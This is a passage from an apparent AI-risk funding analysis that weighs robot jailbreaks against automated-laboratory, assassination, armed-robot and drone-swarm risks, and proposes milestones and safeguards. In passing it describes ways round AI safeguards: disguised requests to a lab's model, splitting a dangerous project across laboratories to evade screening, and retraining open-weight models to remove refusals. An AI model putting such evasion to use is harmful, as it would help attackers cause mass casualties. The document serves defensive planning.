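The furniture task is a good proxy for assembling a weapon because it uses similar skills and involves nothing dangerous. Rivière and Denain require the robot to build a piece it has never trained on, well enough for normal use, within four times the average person's time. In the closest attempt they found, a robot positioned planks of one type while a person put in all the screws. Epoch AI chose the task to measure useful abilities, and using it as a warning sign of misuse is a proposal.

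Transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places, is the main bottleneck. Physical Intelligence, a company that makes robot foundation models, showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but did not show that it could open a different door. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult tasks that included using a key. An attacker who wanted a robot to do something unusual would probably have to train it first, which takes equipment, time and skill.

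Some robots can already work for long periods without human intervention. One folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate. But repeating one task is much easier than completing a chain of different steps, where an early mistake can ruin the rest. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish a 20-step job only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore make a previously unworkable plan practical.

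Progress may also be faster than experts expect. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of dexterity challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, having expected some of the tasks to require a sense of touch. But each skill still took hundreds of demonstrations by a human operator. Robots were also still far from competent in ordinary homes, failing 88% of household tasks according to Stanford's latest AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

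A new general-purpose language model could make robots much more capable, so a funder who watches only robotics companies could miss the change. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller trained for movement. In a later test with robot dogs, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7's gains came from general improvements to the model, with no concerted effort on robotics.

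### Automated laboratories

According to a footnote in *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a system could pose a catastrophic risk without a robot army if it could attack world leaders or autonomously operate biological laboratories. The laboratory capability matters most to this comparison because jailbreaking a robot that had it could start an epidemic.

An automated laboratory could do the hands-on work that most participants in the 2025 trial failed to complete. If an attacker used a disguised request to get the laboratory's model to do this work, they would no longer need hands-on skill, and the safeguards on dangerous information and on the robot would have failed together.

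Parry and colleagues' median forecaster expected the yearly risk of a large outbreak to rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if many more novices succeeded with chatbots. If automated laboratories raised the risk by the same amount and each outbreak killed 100,000 people, they would add 400 expected deaths a year, 800 times the worked example's figure for ordinary robot jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because the forecasters were considering help from chatbots.

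Automated laboratories could also arrive before capable household robots. Rivière and Denain found that robots handle objects best where the surroundings stay the same and engineers can design them around the machine. Those conditions are easier to create in a laboratory than in a kitchen. Home robots fail at 88% of household tasks, but that is little reassurance about laboratories where specialised machines only move plates and liquids.

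Companies already offer "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and machines run the experiments. People still supply materials, maintain the equipment and deal with failures, which gives them chances to notice something suspicious. There appears to be no public evidence of a laboratory that can take a dangerous virus from a genetic sequence to a finished product without human help.

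The milestone to watch for is an unattended laboratory that accepts work from outside customers and can complete a long, unfamiliar biological experiment from a general goal. Testers could check for this ability safely by using a harmless organism. The milestone would justify more money for checking customers, screening the whole series of experiments they request, and requiring a person to approve risky work. Screening each request separately wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could split a dangerous project among several laboratories.

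Vermeer and colleagues suggest a stronger measure, a ban on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials unless the benefits justify the extreme risk. Including delivery matters because a system that could also release what it makes would leave nobody in a position to object. A complete ban on automated biology would sacrifice much more, because the same laboratories could speed up vaccine research.

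### Attacks on leaders, armed robots and swarms

A robot that kills a head of state might kill only one person directly, but the larger danger is that the killing could start a war, especially if nobody knew who had sent the robot. In 2018, drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech, and he survived. That attack required no jailbreak, so a more capable robot would mainly add the ability to find and follow its target without an operator.

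A funder could watch for cheap robots that can recognise a named person and pursue them through a crowd or building. Protecting likely targets would probably help more against such robots than making language models safer. Vermeer and colleagues would keep even simple robots out of military command centres and the Oval Office, where the danger of spying or sabotage far outweighs the labour saved.

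Armed robots raise the harm from a successful jailbreak because the attacker no longer has to find a weapon. The Thermonator, a robot that carries a flamethrower, is already on sale. Vermeer and colleagues propose that governments ban weapons on civilian robots. Their paper does not cover a state's use of its own robots in warfare, so it provides little guidance on military systems.

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) reports that cheap autonomous robots that can cope with disrupted communications are transforming important parts of modern warfare. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack several air bases, but people planned and directed that operation. The milestone for jailbreaks would be a military letting a language model choose targets or pass on orders to weapons, because an attacker could then try to mislead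 the model.

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so one operator can direct many of them. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn has argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill many people and can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

The objection is that a drone swarm is a large number of small weapons. If one drone in five killed one person, an attacker would need to buy, arm and launch 5,000 drones to kill 1,000 people. A contagious disease, by contrast, keeps spreading after the attacker releases it. Defenders can also shoot down or jam some drones, although jamming works less well on drones that need no outside signal.

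Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A United Nations commission in 1948 defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus future weapons with comparable destructive effects. US criminal law also includes ordinary bombs and grenades, so a single drone carrying a grenade could qualify. The label may affect treaties and prison sentences, but a funder who wants to prevent deaths should look at how many drones an attacker could realistically launch. States can already launch enough to cause catastrophic harm. How many a terrorist group could launch depends on its access to explosives as well as drones.

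Swarms therefore strengthen the case for arms control and drone defence much more than the case for jailbreak research. That would change if attackers could take over large swarms by misleading the models that control them.

### Changes that would make information safeguards less valuable

The ranking could also change if adding safeguards to chatbots no longer prevented much harm. This would happen if open-weight models caught up with closed models, which they trail by about four months, at least in virology. Better filters on closed models would then protect only against people who didn't download an open-weight model instead.

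Independent testers could detect this by giving the same biology tests to each new open-weight model and the leading closed ones. They would need to test versions of the open-weight models retrained to stop refusing. The results would show how many months of protection a closed model's safeguards still provide.

Universal screening of DNA orders would also reduce the value of chatbot safeguards. The United States has imposed new rules, but attackers can order from other countries, and some laboratories own machines that make DNA on site. Good signs would be that every country with major suppliers requires screening by law, that the rules cover those machines, and that suppliers consistently catch undercover test orders.

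Even very good screening alone wouldn't reverse the ranking in the worked example. If it removed three-quarters of the biological harm that chatbot safeguards could otherwise prevent, $10 million spent on the safeguards would save about two lives a year instead of 8.5. That is still about 20 times the figure for robots.

A new laboratory trial could have a larger effect. If novices using the best 2026 models again did no better than novices using only the internet, a funder might lower the estimate of AI's added risk. But one trial probably couldn't justify the 85-fold cut that would make the two problems equal, because it wouldn't measure how much the models help skilled attackers.

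None of these changes would make robots more dangerous. If filters on closed models stop working, the money might do more good in outbreak detection or vaccines than in robot safety. A funder who initially compared only two options should then reconsider the whole list.

### How long to wait

Waiting saves money if robots never become common, or if their designs change so much that today's defences no longer work on them. It also lets researchers learn from real incidents. But defences take time. Two years passed between the RoboPAIR attack and the first comparison of six guardrails on the same robot, and the European Union allowed more than three years between adopting its Machinery Regulation and applying it.

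The threshold for expanding the work can allow for the time needed to build defences. On the lower humanoid forecast, total shipments would pass the break-even point of 850,000 around the middle of 2030, and would be about 120,000 three years earlier. A funder who wants defences ready by the break-even point should therefore expand the work at around 120,000 robots, or in 2027 on this forecast. A break-even point of 8.5 million robots would leave several more years. Including LLM-controlled service robots in the count could make either date earlier.

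Some defences can wait longer than others. A company can add a software filter to robots already in use, much as Waymo updated its cars within weeks of deciding on a recall. It can't easily add a separate safety controller, a wired update port or a weaker motor to a robot in somebody's home. Vermeer and colleagues recommend acting now because designs and standards are still easy to change. This is a good argument for early work on hardware and standards, but a weaker one for perfecting guardrails on models that companies will soon replace.

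Some milestones are also too dangerous to wait for. A funder can learn from the first hundred minor robot injuries and still prevent most of the later ones, but the first epidemic from an automated laboratory could kill more people than centuries of the ordinary robot attacks in the worked example. Controls on these laboratories should therefore be in place before they are capable of causing an epidemic, while large programmes against ordinary robot jailbreaks can wait for evidence that the number of robots or attacks is rising.

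In the table, "named" means that a source identifies the capability as dangerous, and "proposed" means that the threshold comes from the reasoning above.

| Milestone | Basis | Observable sign | State in late 2026 | Change in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850,000 LLM-controlled robots near people | Proposed | Makers' counts of robots in use | No count; about 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year | Expand shared tests and guardrails from about 120,000 |
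| Remote misuse of ordinary customers' robots | Proposed | Public demonstration over the internet | Known attacks mostly need access or closeness | Fund security tests of remote connections |
| One flaw controls thousands of dangerous machines | Named by Vermeer and colleagues, number proposed | Fleet-wide recalls; robots per update server | Waymo's fleet of 3,871 has shared defects; no known mass hijacking | Test update systems and add independent shutdown |
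| Unsafe actions spread between robots in use | Proposed | Spread across real teams or different owners | Shown mainly in simulation | Small studies now, more if robots of different makers start to exchange messages |
| Robot gathers parts and assembles a weapon | Named by the Physical AI Safety Institute, test proposed | Robot builds unfamiliar furniture from one instruction | Early research | Add robot misuse to laboratories' severe-risk frameworks |
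| Laboratory does biological work alone | Named by Coefficient Giving | Long, unfamiliar experiment with no staff | No public example of the full process | Fund customer and experiment screening before this point |
| Robot finds and attacks a leader alone | Named by Coefficient Giving | Cheap robots that pursue a named person | Drone attacks have occurred; full autonomy unclear | Protect likely targets and restrict armed civilian robots |
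| Language model directs an armed swarm | Proposed | Military lets a model choose targets or relay orders | Autonomous weapons spreading; extent of language-model control unclear | Fund military jailbreak tests and arms control |
| Open-weight models match closed ones on dangerous biology | Proposed | Equal scores after retraining to remove refusals | About four months behind in general ability | Move money from chatbot filters to other biosecurity |
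| Universal DNA screening | Proposed | Suppliers everywhere catch test orders | New US rules, incomplete worldwide | Spend less on extra filters and keep auditing suppliers |
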